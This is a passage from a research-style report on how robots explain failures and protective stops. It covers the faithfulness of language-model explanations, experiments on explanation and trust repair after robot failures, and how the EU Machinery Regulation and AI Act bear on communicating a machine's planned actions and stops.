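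Human evaluators judged 88.4% of REFLECT's explanations correct and informative for simulated failures in carrying out a plan, and 84.2% for simulated failures in the plan itself. The simulator supplied the correct identity and state of every object in these tests. For real failures, which a person staged by remotely controlling a robot arm, the figures fell to 68.8% (11 of 16) and 78.6% (11 of 14). Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to perception errors. Without sound, the system explained only half of the 16 real failures in carrying out a plan.

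This approach suits failures that no rule covers, such as a dropped pot. It is a poor way to explain a protective stop, because the safety layer already has the reason and inferring it again from images could introduce errors. REFLECT also assumes that nothing else in the surroundings moves during the task, which is rarely true on a building site.

### When a fluent explanation is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual reasons for a decision. Miller distinguishes this from a justification, which argues that a decision was good without necessarily describing how the system made it. For example, "Paused for your safety" would justify almost any stop. Miller also notes that a designer who wants people to trust a system might prefer a convincing explanation to the true one. Choosing the convincing one would be dangerous around a robot holding a steel beam, because workers use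 the explanation to decide where to stand.

Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the robot's logs may make up an answer. Access helps but doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model information from an assistive robot's modules. The system scored between 78% and 100% on different sets of test questions, well above a model that lacked this information. In an early trial, though, the language model concluded that a "greenish mug" was present because the robot had recorded a green apple.

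A faithful explanation can also mislead if a sensor was wrong. Suppose mud on the lens lowers the construction robot's visibility score just as a forklift passes. The robot says it stopped because of the forklift, so the workers wait for the forklift to leave, but the robot still doesn't move. An explanation based on the Cruise car's mistaken record of a side impact would have been misleading in the same way.

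Answers to what-if questions carry the greatest risk because people act on them. If the scanner places a worker half a metre too far from the robot, the robot may tell them they can stay where they are while it lifts the beam. Here too, the message should keep sensor readings separate from their interpretation: "Camera visibility is too low. A forklift may be blocking the view." A worker who sees that the forklift has gone then has a reason to check the lens.

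### Checking explanations

Engineers can test explanations in several ways, each of which catches different errors:

- **Compare the answer with the decision record.** A program can reject any answer that mentions a constraint, object or value that is not in the record. This catches inventions but not omissions.
- **Remove the stated cause and run the decision again.** If the robot would still have stopped, the explanation is incomplete. In the worked example above, this check would reveal that the worker's distance was only one of two reasons.
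- **Disguise a familiar situation.** Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, asked language models why a simulated spacecraft had crashed, then hid the name of the well-known test environment and reordered the data. The quality of the explanations stayed about the same or rose slightly, which suggests that the models were not just reciting what they remembered. However, GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own.
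- **Cause failures on purpose.** Engineers can cover a lens or move a scanner out of alignment and see whether the explanation identifies the fault. Only a test like this, with a cause known from outside the robot, can expose a faithful account of a false reading.

Some errors will still get through. Gilpin (2023) points out in *Accountability Layers* that people can correct or retract a mistaken explanation, but that there is no way to do this for a machine-generated one. A construction robot could store each answer with the decision record it came from. If a technician later found mud on the lens, the site manager could identify the workers who had received the wrong explanation and correct it.

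## Experiments on explanation and trust after a robot fails

An explanation that matches the robot's decision record can still confuse a worker or make them rely on the robot too much. To measure such effects, researchers make a robot fail on purpose, vary what it tells the people around it, and compare their responses. Suppose the construction robot pauses with its steel beam because a forklift is blocking the camera. An explanation could then affect four different outcomes:

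- **Understanding:** the worker knows that the camera's view is blocked.
- **Recovery:** the worker does something that gets the robot going again, such as moving the forklift.
- **Stated trust:** the worker gives the robot a high rating for reliability in a questionnaire.
- **Appropriate reliance:** the worker lets the robot carry on when it is working properly and steps in or keeps away when it is not.

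A message can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Appropriate reliance matters most for safety, but few experiments measure it.

### Understanding what went wrong

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which facts help untrained people diagnose a fault. Seventy online participants saw pictures and animations of a simulated robot that had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They first diagnosed six failures without help. For the next twelve, one group still received no explanation, and each of the other four groups received a different kind. The shortest kind named only the step that had failed, for example that the robot could not find the carton. The others added the cause (something was hiding the carton), the last step that had worked, or both.

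Participants who learned the cause improved more than those who learned only which step had failed or who received no explanation. Based on the reported statistics, this difference in explanation accounted for about 17% of the variation in improvement. Participants who learned the cause were also better at suggesting a fix than those who received no explanation. Mentioning the last successful step helped compared with no explanation, but the reported comparisons don't show that it adds much once people know the cause.

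In a second experiment with 41 people, a small neural network wrote the explanations. Participants identified faults about as well with these as with explanations written by people. Ten versions of the network gave the right explanation 82% of the time on average, and the experiment used the best one. The scores combine cases with right and wrong explanations, so they do not show how well participants identified faults after a wrong one.

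LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared explanations before and after a failure. They showed 186 online participants videos of a real robot that collected screws for gearbox kits while an experimenter interfered. Each participant watched three videos, one with each kind of message:

- The bare message reported only that the robot could not complete its task.
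- The late explanation came after the failure and named the step that had gone wrong.
- The early explanation came from a program that monitored the conditions for each step. When a condition no longer held, the robot announced the problem and which step it would be unable to do.

The table shows how many participants then picked the true cause from a list.

| What went wrong | Bare message | Late explanation | Early explanation |
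|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray for the screws was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The early explanation worked best each time, but it also contained more information, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and content. The late explanation for the empty bin was roughly that the robot could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. This was true, but 52% of participants concluded that the robot had failed to see screws that were there, compared with 5% after the bare message. On a factory floor, those participants might have checked the camera when they only needed to refill the bin.

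Late explanations also made people more confident in their diagnosis, with an average of 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 after the bare message. Yet they did not improve accuracy when someone had moved the bin. Even after the bare message, participants were fairly sure of their answers, although most of those answers were wrong in two of the three situations.

### Getting the robot going again

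Choosing a cause from a list is easier than fixing a robot. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 55 people fill a shelf together with Baxter, a two-armed robot. Over four rounds, the robot failed to pick up some objects, to carry others because they were too heavy, and to place others because it could not reach the right part of the shelf. It then asked for help with one of three spoken messages:

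- The brief message named the failed step and asked the person to do it.
- The medium message added the cause.
- The full message added the last step that had worked and made the request more specific.

When the robot failed to pick something up, everybody solved the problem whichever message they heard, because they could see what to do. But when the robot could not reach the shelf, 18% of participants in the first round placed the object correctly after the brief message, compared with 61% after the full one. Many of the others probably put it on the upper shelf without realising that it belonged on the lower one.

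The researchers also tested whether the robot could say less as people gained experience. These are the numbers of people who solved the shelf problem in the last two rounds, out of 11 in each group:

| Messages over the four rounds | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 2 | 2 |
| Always medium | 5 | 4 |
| Always full | 8 | 8 |
| Full, medium, brief, then gestures only | 2 | 5 |
| Full, then brief three times | 4 | 7 |

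The medium message already gave the cause, that the destination was out of reach. The full message also included a request for the person to put the object on the part of the shelf the robot couldn't reach. The specific request may therefore have helped more than the cause did. This supports telling people what must happen before a robot that has stopped for safety can resume, as well as why it stopped.

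The data are too limited to support Khanna and colleagues' conclusion that people who received less and less detail did about as well in the end as those who always received the full message. In the third round, two of the 11 people whose messages lost detail slowly solved the problem, compared with eight of the 11 who still heard the full message. The paper's results are also inconsistent, since the slowly fading group got worse in the last round according to the text but improved on this problem according to the table. It would be safer to shorten a message only after the person has solved that particular problem.

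More detail did not always help. When an object was too heavy, six of 11 people solved the problem in the first round after the medium message, and nine of 11 did after the brief one. The difference could be due to chance, and everyone who heard the medium message succeeded in later rounds.

Participants' satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three messages in the first round, even though success on the shelf problem more than tripled. A company that chose its messages by satisfaction surveys could easily have kept the brief one.

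### Trust after a freeze, a wrong move or a refusal

The most recent of these experiments with a physical robot comes from the University of Melbourne. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six picture puzzles with a TIAGo, the same kind of robot as in the HEXAR experiments. The robot worked normally on the first puzzle and made one planned mistake in each of three later ones. It froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grasp a piece and carried on as if it had.

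Each participant saw the robot respond to these mistakes in three ways. It ignored the mistake, acknowledged it vaguely or explained what had happened. In the vague acknowledgement, the robot apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. When it explained, it named the mistake, apologised and made any necessary fixes itself.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first mistake. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, both the vague and the full reaction led to significantly higher trust than silence. Trust did not differ significantly between the two reactions, although in the full version the robot also repaired its mistake. Some participants found the vague version's request for help useful, but others thought the robot was handing its job to them.

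After the freeze, neither reaction made a significant difference. Tabatabaei and colleagues write in their discussion that acknowledging the freeze lowered trust, but their statistical comparisons do not support this. They suggest that people treat short pauses as normal processing time, so calling one a failure may draw attention to something they would have ignored.

The freeze is the closest these experiments come to a protective stop, but it had no safety reason, it ended without help, and the robot explained it only afterwards, citing unspecified "technical issues". The participants had nothing to decide, whereas a worker who has to choose whether to walk past a raised beam needs information during the stop. The result therefore supports keeping messages about harmless pauses short, but not leaving protective stops unexplained.

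Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, viewers bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Freezing and dropping objects hurt the robot's perceived reliability more than picking the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place, and some viewers even mistook wrong choices for successes. By contrast, participants in the Melbourne experiment rated the freeze as the least serious mistake. One possible reason is that the Melbourne robot resumed and finished its move, so the pause only caused a delay.

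Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Garcia and colleagues in which a robot entering people's personal space reduced trust more than one stopping abruptly. If this holds more widely, designers should not weaken a protective stop just to preserve trust in the robot.

A safety layer can also refuse a request while everything is working. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested such a refusal in a computer game with 38 players, 14 in person and the rest online. Each player searched a burning building with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire for 30 seconds because it was leading somebody out of the building, where the player could not see it. Half the players received the message "I'm busy", and the others received a message with the explanation that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The table shows their average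 trust on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely by the end. A questionnaire given only at the moment of refusal would have missed the recovery. The paper also reports that trust on a longer questionnaire fell significantly without the explanation but not with it. This is weak evidence that the explanation helped, because the two falls were nearly the same size, at 6.4 and 5.8 points. "I'm busy" is also curt, so some of the explanation's benefit may have come from its politer tone. Players needed the robot for some of the fires, so the game could not test whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

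### Apologies, promises and repeated failures

Researchers use the term "trust repair" for attempts to win back confidence. The usual methods are apologies, promises, explanations and denials. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, found that the same apology could work or fail depending on when people read it.

In an online experiment, 319 participants followed a guide robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot took either a direct route or a pointless detour. A fire alarm then went off, and participants had 30 seconds to choose between following the robot again and finding their own way out. The robot was followed by 71% of participants after a direct route and 24% after a detour.

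An apology or promise straight after the detour did not significantly increase the number of people who followed the robot in the emergency. When the robot instead displayed the message during the emergency, as people were deciding whether to follow it, they followed it about as often as if it had never made the detour. Robinette and colleagues suspect that a promise to do better "this time" is more convincing than a promise about next time, since there may not be a next time.

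The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the direct comparison between an early and a late apology was not significant. The researchers also excluded the 29% of people who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results describe people who noticed it. Many people might miss the message in a real emergency.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In 2021, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested four trust-repair messages on 164 people who worked with a virtual robot that loaded boxes and sometimes picked the wrong one, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Explanations did the most for the robot's perceived integrity, the belief that it acts in good faith. *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), by the same researchers, tested all four messages over several failures, and the school reports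 that none fully restored trust. Robert warned that people may start to work around a robot they no longer trust. If the robot has a safety layer, that could mean ignoring a justified stop.

There are several possible reasons why repair fades:

- **A broken promise may count as another failure.** Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and failed again than when it had not responded at all.
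- **There may be too little time to recover.** Webb and colleagues point out that in Esterwood and Robert's experiment, the next failure may have come before trust could grow back. In their own game, recovery took several more fires.
- **Different failures may suggest that the whole robot is unreliable.** In Melbourne, people rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure if it differed from the first. Their trust did not differ significantly, though.

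Esterwood acknowledges in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) that earlier work had not established whether a trust-repair method helps after the first failure and then stops working, so the reason for the decline is still unresolved.

Good performance may restore trust more than any message. In the betting experiment, a success right after a failure improved the robot's perceived reliability as much as any other success, without an apology or explanation. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes similar results for construction-style tasks, in which a robot delivered materials or gathered information. Trust rose quickly after successes and dropped sharply after failures. When the robot responded to a failure with facial expressions and sounds, people felt better about the interaction, but their belief that the robot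 was capable was only partly restored.

This is encouraging for safety, since trust that follows performance is at least partly calibrated. But people may also come to trust a robot because they get used to it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which trust in a small humanoid rose over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same.

### The fire evacuation

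The main objection to trying to preserve people's trust in a robot is that they sometimes trust a faulty one far too much. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes the best-known example.

The experiment was a physical version of the simulated evacuation. Each of the 26 participants first followed a guide robot in a real building, and the robot guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and filled the area with artificial smoke, and the robot offered to lead the way out. All 26 followed it, including the 13 it had guided badly.

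With only 13 people in that group, the true share who would follow the robot could be as low as about 80%. That is still far above the 24% who followed an unreliable robot in the online simulation. Robinette had expected the earlier mistakes to discourage people from following the robot. According to I-Connect007, the researchers suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure.

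The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several less worrying explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have guessed that the fire was not real, followed the robot to be polite, or thought that the experiment required it. Many were young university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. If participants were mainly cooperating with the researchers, the result is weak evidence of how people would behave in a real fire.

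This can't be ruled out, but it is less reassuring given how hard it was to stop people following the robot. The researchers managed it only by having the robot make mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some people followed it in the wrong direction, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Whatever their reasons, they gave more weight to the robot's instruction than to what they could see.

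In the real building, people forgave the robot immediately without any apology, so a message that persuaded them to stop following it would have been more useful. The simulation had suggested a different priority for the design of safety layers, which was to give robots better apologies, because the online participants had seemed too unwilling to forgive.

### Reasons that nobody checks

In the online evacuation, the robot could also display the message "This exit is closer" during the alarm. This made people significantly more likely to follow the robot after a detour. Participants did not check the claim, which was not really true because the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one.

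An empty speech bubble at the same moment had no significant effect, so people needed something that sounded like a reason, even a poor one, and not just a signal from the robot. Other experiments support this. In Esterwood and Robert's first study, the robot explained a wrong box by saying that it had the wrong serial number, which does little more than restate the mistake. Webb and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors restored trust better than admitting a fault in the robot's ability or integrity.

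A company that chose its messages by how much trust they restored might therefore choose excuses. It could do this without lying, since almost every failure has some outside cause. The construction robot could truthfully blame the forklift every time, even if a dirty lens made its camera unusually easy to block.

Explanations can also raise trust without improving the robot. In the Melbourne experiment, the vague acknowledgement led participants to rate the robot as more reliable, consistent, competent and skilled, although it had made the same mistake as the silent robot and left the participant to fix it. Some increase was reasonable, because a robot that detects its mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, but detecting that something might be wrong doesn't make its next grasp more likely to succeed.

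The trust ratings in the gearbox experiment have a similar problem, because they don't show whether trust rose by the right amount. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 3.66 with the bare message, 4.08 with the late explanation and 4.47 with the early one, although the robot could not finish its task in any condition. The early warning did reflect a real ability to detect problems, which deserves some extra trust. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend early explanations partly because higher trust could lead more people to adopt robots.

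An invented example shows why higher trust can be both helpful and dangerous. Suppose a guide robot gives 100 instructions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| Message | People follow when it is right | People follow when it is wrong | Good decisions | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 56 | 12 |
| A persuasive reason | 90% | 90% | 74 | 18 |
| An honest report of how reliable it is at that moment | 85% | 30% | 82 | 6 |

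The persuasive reason improves the average decision because the robot is usually right, but it also leads people to follow 50% more wrong instructions. The average is a poor guide if one of those instructions could lead someone into a fire. Explanations should widen the gap between how often people follow a robot that is right and how often they follow one that is wrong.

### Designing for calibrated trust

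A robot can widen that gap by stating its uncertainty. The vague message in Melbourne is the nearest test, and it shows that admitting uncertainty need not destroy trust. But the robot used it only after real mistakes, and always in the same words. To calibrate trust, the wording has to change with the robot's reliability. "I am not sure this is the right exit" is useful if the robot displays it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If the message appears every time, people will learn to ignore it, just as they learn to ignore false stops.

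The finding on timing could serve the same purpose. Robinette and colleagues recommend that a robot wait to address its earlier mistake until people have to decide whether to trust it again. A promise made then will persuade people whether or not the robot has improved. A guide robot could instead display, "My last route was slow, and I have not checked this one. Follow the exit signs if you can see them." None of these experiments tested such a warning, and the evacuation in the real building suggests that some people would follow the robot anyway.

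After repeated errors, a robot may need to change what it does as well as what it says. In the construction-style tasks, people became less willing to rely on the robot after only two errors. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that repeated errors trigger a mode in which the robot verifies its work, asks a person for confirmation or uses a safer fallback. Like an apology, this form of graceful degradation reassures people who trust the robot too little, but it also protects those who trust it too much. For example, a guide robot that has taken two wrong turns could stop leading and direct people to the marked exits.

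Webb and colleagues argue that restoring just enough trust for the team to keep working may be more realistic than restoring it to its old level, and may avoid overtrust. They gave players a short training session beforehand on what the robot could do. For a hospital robot, such training could include a deliberate failure, so that staff learn what its warnings look like before they depend on them.

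Xu and colleagues plan to study how their dialogue system for construction robots affects trust calibration, and to make the robot's safety rules account for uncertain sensor readings. That change could also improve explanations, because a robot that estimates its uncertainty about the forklift can report it to the worker.

### How strong the evidence is

The experiments differ greatly in how close they come to a person standing next to a real robot:

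| Source | People | Setting | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 70 and 41 | Online, simulated robot | Understanding and proposed fixes |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | 186 | Online, videos of a real robot | Understanding and stated trust |
| Khanna and colleagues | 55 | Real robot | Recovery and satisfaction |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | 54 | Real robot | Stated trust and perceived intelligence |
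| Webb and colleagues | 38 | Computer game | Stated trust |
| Robinette and colleagues | 319 | Online, simulated evacuation | Whether people followed |
| Georgia Tech Research Institute | 26 | Real robot and staged fire | Whether people followed |

The best-supported result is that people understand a failure better when they learn its cause than when they learn only which step failed. Two online experiments found this, one with a simulated robot and the other with videos of a real one. The work with Baxter shows that people may also need a specific request, and that explanation matters little when the fix is obvious. Studies using videos, games and real robots have also firmly established that trust falls sharply after a failure.

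Some results from videos seem to carry over to real robots. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) tested four ways of explaining failures with 24 people in person. Their results were consistent with an earlier online study, and participants judged spoken explanations to be more human-like than gestures or images. But judgements about how human-like a message is can carry over more easily than decisions made under pressure. The two evacuation experiments had almost opposite results on whether people would follow a robot that had made a mistake.

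The advice to reduce detail over time rests on groups of 11 participants, and the advantage of a late promise comes from one simulation. The evidence for trust repair can be even weaker. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), an operator secretly controlled a humanoid robot 32 centimetres tall. Trust rose significantly after the robot tried to repair it, but technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants in the analysis. The result suggests that the method is worth testing again, but the sample is too small to estimate how well it works.

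The experiments also leave severe failures largely untested. Ethics rules required every failure in Melbourne to be harmless, and most other experiments involved misplaced objects or lost time. Khanna and colleagues cite earlier work by Correia and colleagues in which justifying a failure reduced the damage to trust only when the consequences were minor. An apology that works after a robot misplaces a puzzle piece may therefore have no effect after it knocks somebody over.

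None of these experiments tested explanations of a real protective stop. They also provide little evidence about explanations from current language models, since Love and colleagues graded those explanations for accuracy but did not test how users responded.

A more useful experiment would put people beside a physical robot whose decisions to stop or carry on are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Half the people would receive an explanation, and the researchers would record when people relied on the robot and when they overruled it. Suppose a good explanation cut the share of people who follow a wrong instruction from 60% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 95 people in each group, more than took part in any of the experiments with real robots described here.

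## A law that asks machines to say what they will do and why

So far, manufacturers have largely decided whether a robot explains what it does. That will change for some machines in the European Union on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation sets the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before a company can sell it or put it to use. It covers factory arms, warehouse robots and humanoids, but not motor vehicles such as robotaxis.

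### The duty to communicate planned actions

The new duty is in Annex III, section 1.1.6, point (g). It concerns machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine in two ways:

- It must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement.
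- It must inform operators, in a way they can understand, of "its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)".

Point (g) is narrower than it first appears because it belongs to section 1.1.6, which covers ergonomics and aims to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. It is one of seven principles that manufacturers must take into account. Other sections deal with preventing collisions.

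The duty also concerns planned actions, so it clearly covers a construction robot that is about to lift a beam. It less clearly entitles a worker to know why the robot stopped two minutes ago. But restarting is a planned action, so the duty does cover the most useful part of a stop message, such as "Work will resume automatically when the view is clear".

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". If a company trains a robot's person detector before delivery and never changes it afterwards, the robot's behaviour is learned but does not evolve in use, and a manufacturer could argue that point (g) does not apply. The Regulation also gives no scale for "levels of autonomy". KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, points out that the car industry's levels do not transfer easily to other machines.

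### Stopping and losing power

Section 1.2.4 covers three kinds of stop:

- **A normal stop** brings the machine safely to a halt and then cuts the power to its motors, much like stop category 1.
- **An operational stop** leaves the power on, as in category 2, and the control system must check that the machine stays stopped.
- **An emergency stop** must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them.

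The rule on emergency stops allows graceful fallbacks, such as a gripper that opens to free a trapped hand. A manufacturer can leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

Under section 1.2.6, a power failure must not create a hazardous situation, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. CEN, a European standards body, says the rule now also covers network connections, which is a change from the old directive. The soup carrier's gripper would not be allowed to drop the pot if the power failed. The early version of Digit that fell over when it lost contact with its external safety controller would have needed barriers to keep people away.

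Section 3.3.3 exempts the travel of mobile robots from the rules on stopping in section 1.2.4. A warehouse robot's arm must still follow those rules, while its wheels must be able to slow down and stop safely with every load, speed, floor surface and slope that the manufacturer allows for.

### Where the duties conflict

A robot may have to brake hard to avoid a person, but this can make its load fall. Suppose a warehouse robot carries a stack of boxes 1.8 metres tall and 0.4 metres deep. If the stack behaves like one solid block, it starts to tip when the robot brakes harder than 9.81 × 0.4/1.8, or about 2.2 metres per second squared.

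| Speed | Braking | Distance while braking | Does the stack start to tip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.28 m | Yes |
| 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.56 m | No |
| 1.0 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.25 m | No |

The robot can meet both duties by driving more slowly whenever it carries a tall load. Like the arm that slows down before it stops, it is safer because it acts before an emergency begins.

Explaining more can also conflict with section 1.7.1.1, under which the information needed to control a machine must be easy to understand and "shall not be excessive to the extent of overloading the operator". Suppose one person looks after 20 robots that each stop six times an hour. If every stop produces a message, the operator receives one every 30 seconds. If nine out of ten stops end within ten seconds and the robots report only the longer ones, the operator receives one every five minutes. A warning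 about a raised load should still appear immediately, because somebody may already be walking towards the load.

Section 1.7.1 adds that information and warnings should preferably be symbols or pictograms. An arrow can show that a robot is about to turn left, but it is hard to draw "I am waiting because a forklift is blocking my camera". Words can express the reason, but they must be in a language that users easily understand, and a warehouse's staff may not all share one.

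A lost connection creates another conflict. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely, and under section 3.2.4 they must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. If a robot loses its connection in front of a fire exit, a strict reading of section 3.2.4 keeps it there, even though under section 1.2.6 a lost connection must not create a hazard. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by letting the robot enter the exit area only when its connection is working and it has room to drive straight through, but the connection could still fail on the way.

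### What a warehouse robot's maker would have to show

One example is a wheeled robot with an arm that carries boxes through aisles where people are also picking orders. It keeps learning better routes after the manufacturer delivers it, so it is self-evolving on almost any reading of the term. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment that covers foreseeable changes in the robot's behaviour. The table gives examples of evidence the manufacturer could offer for the main duties.

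| Duty | Possible evidence | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Remain safe if the power or network fails | Repeated failures at full load on the steepest permitted ramp | How many tests are enough |
| Detect people, unless the robot works in a protected enclosure | Rates of missed hazards for people who are walking, crouching or partly hidden | The highest acceptable rate |
| Stay within the defined task and area | Proof that learned routes cannot leave the mapped area | How the proof should cover future learning |
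| Record the safety software's decisions | A decision record for every protective stop | How much detail to store |
| Communicate planned actions | Trials in which operators predict the robot's next move and give the reason | How many operators must get it right |
| Avoid overloading the operator | Message counts from the busiest shift | How many messages are too many |

The fourth duty comes from section 1.2.1, which requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on their safety software's decisions for a year. Xu and colleagues use a similar record to answer workers' questions, but the data kept under this section serve "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and workers have no right to see them. It is unclear whether "exclusively" also stops a company from using the stored data for explanations. The robot could avoid the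 issue by composing its message from live data when it stops.

The manufacturer also has to decide who counts as an operator. The European Union defines operators as the people "installing, operating, adjusting, maintaining, cleaning, repairing or moving" a machine. A technician qualifies, and an order picker who loads the robot probably does. Someone who only walks past does not, but might become an operator by pushing the stalled robot out of the way.

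A passer-by in the danger zone is an "exposed person", not an operator. The first half of point (g) refers to "people", so the robot must still respond appropriately to a passer-by, for example by slowing down. The second half mentions only operators, so the passer-by has no clear right to learn what the robot will do or why. In a care home, this would exclude most of the residents the soup carrier meets.

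Bystanders do have some right to a warning. Section 1.7.1.2 requires a sound or light signal if a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, so a light can be enough under that section. Whether a light is enough under point (g) is less clear, because "such as" introduces the phrase "what it is going to do and why". A manufacturer could argue that these are only examples and that an indicator light communicates a left turn well enough. That argument seems reasonable for an ordinary turn, but it is much weaker for a robot that has stopped with boxes raised above an aisle, because the operator cannot tell from an amber light whether the robot is about to lower them.

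### The AI Act and halting in a safe state

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, comes closer to the idea of graceful failure because it covers the condition a system is left in when it stops. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so engineers have to work out what it means for, say, a robot holding a pot of hot soup.

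The requirement no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, left the wording of point (g) unchanged but moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that carries the full high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The start dates now depend on the type of system:

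| High-risk AI system | When the stop requirement applies |
|---|---|
| A use that the AI Act lists as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that remain fully under the AI Act, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Through new rules in the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the machinery amendment was proposed late and remained contentious for a long time. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomes the amendment because manufacturers will not have to pass two assessments. It estimates that this will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI can kill or seriously injure workers if it fails, so strict requirements are necessary rather than an administrative burden.

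The amendment requires the new rules to give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so its effect on safety will depend on how the Commission writes them. The wait until 2028 also applies to AI in other products. A warehouse robot sold in February 2027 will still have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on stopping.

The amendment may also affect the software that writes explanations. It treats a component as a safety component if it has a safety purpose or if its failure endangers people. The preamble excludes AI meant solely for user assistance, so a language model that rewords a robot's messages would seem to fall outside the definition. But the definition could cover a program that tells a worker where it is safe to stand while a robot lifts a beam, because a wrong answer could endanger the worker.

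### No agreed test for a comprehensible explanation

Manufacturers normally meet broad legal duties by following harmonised standards, which give detailed solutions that the law presumes to be sufficient. KAN's *The new Machinery Regulation and what it means for harmonized standards* (2023) counts more than 800 under the old directive. But Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements*, which matches the new requirements to existing standards, lists only general ergonomics standards for section 1.1.6, on topics such as physical effort, displays, hot surfaces and audible danger signals. A manufacturer can use these to check that an alarm is loud enough, but not that an operator understands why a robot is about to reverse.

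In slides on the new Regulation, CEN-CENELEC (2024) reported a similar problem among the people who write the standards. They did not know which hazard one new requirement addressed or how to interpret "where relevant", and CEN-CENELEC called official guidance essential. The requirement was apparently the one on remote supervision, but point (g) begins with the same words.

The Commission has responded by requesting more standards. Its formal request, which iTeh's *M/605* dates to 20 January 2025, includes work on machines with self-evolving behaviour. The Commission has also invited experts to help with a guide to the Regulation, according to *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, a page from FEES, Europe's federation of ergonomics societies. EU-OSHA's *Guidance on the application of the essential health and safety requirements* describes a precedent, the guidance that the Commission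 issued in 2010 on the old directive's ergonomic rules. None of this yet provides a test for point (g).

The revised ISO 13482 could offer further guidance for service robots such as the soup carrier. It covers personal and professional robots outside industry and medicine, whereas ISO 10218 covers industrial arms and ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that balance. The final draft reached the formal approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/FDIS 13482*, and was still there in June 2026. ISO says the main additions are conditions for physical contact and information on the reliability of safety functions, so the revision may do little to settle what counts as a good explanation.

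IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer. It has separate scales for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The scale for users runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5:

| Level | What the user gets |
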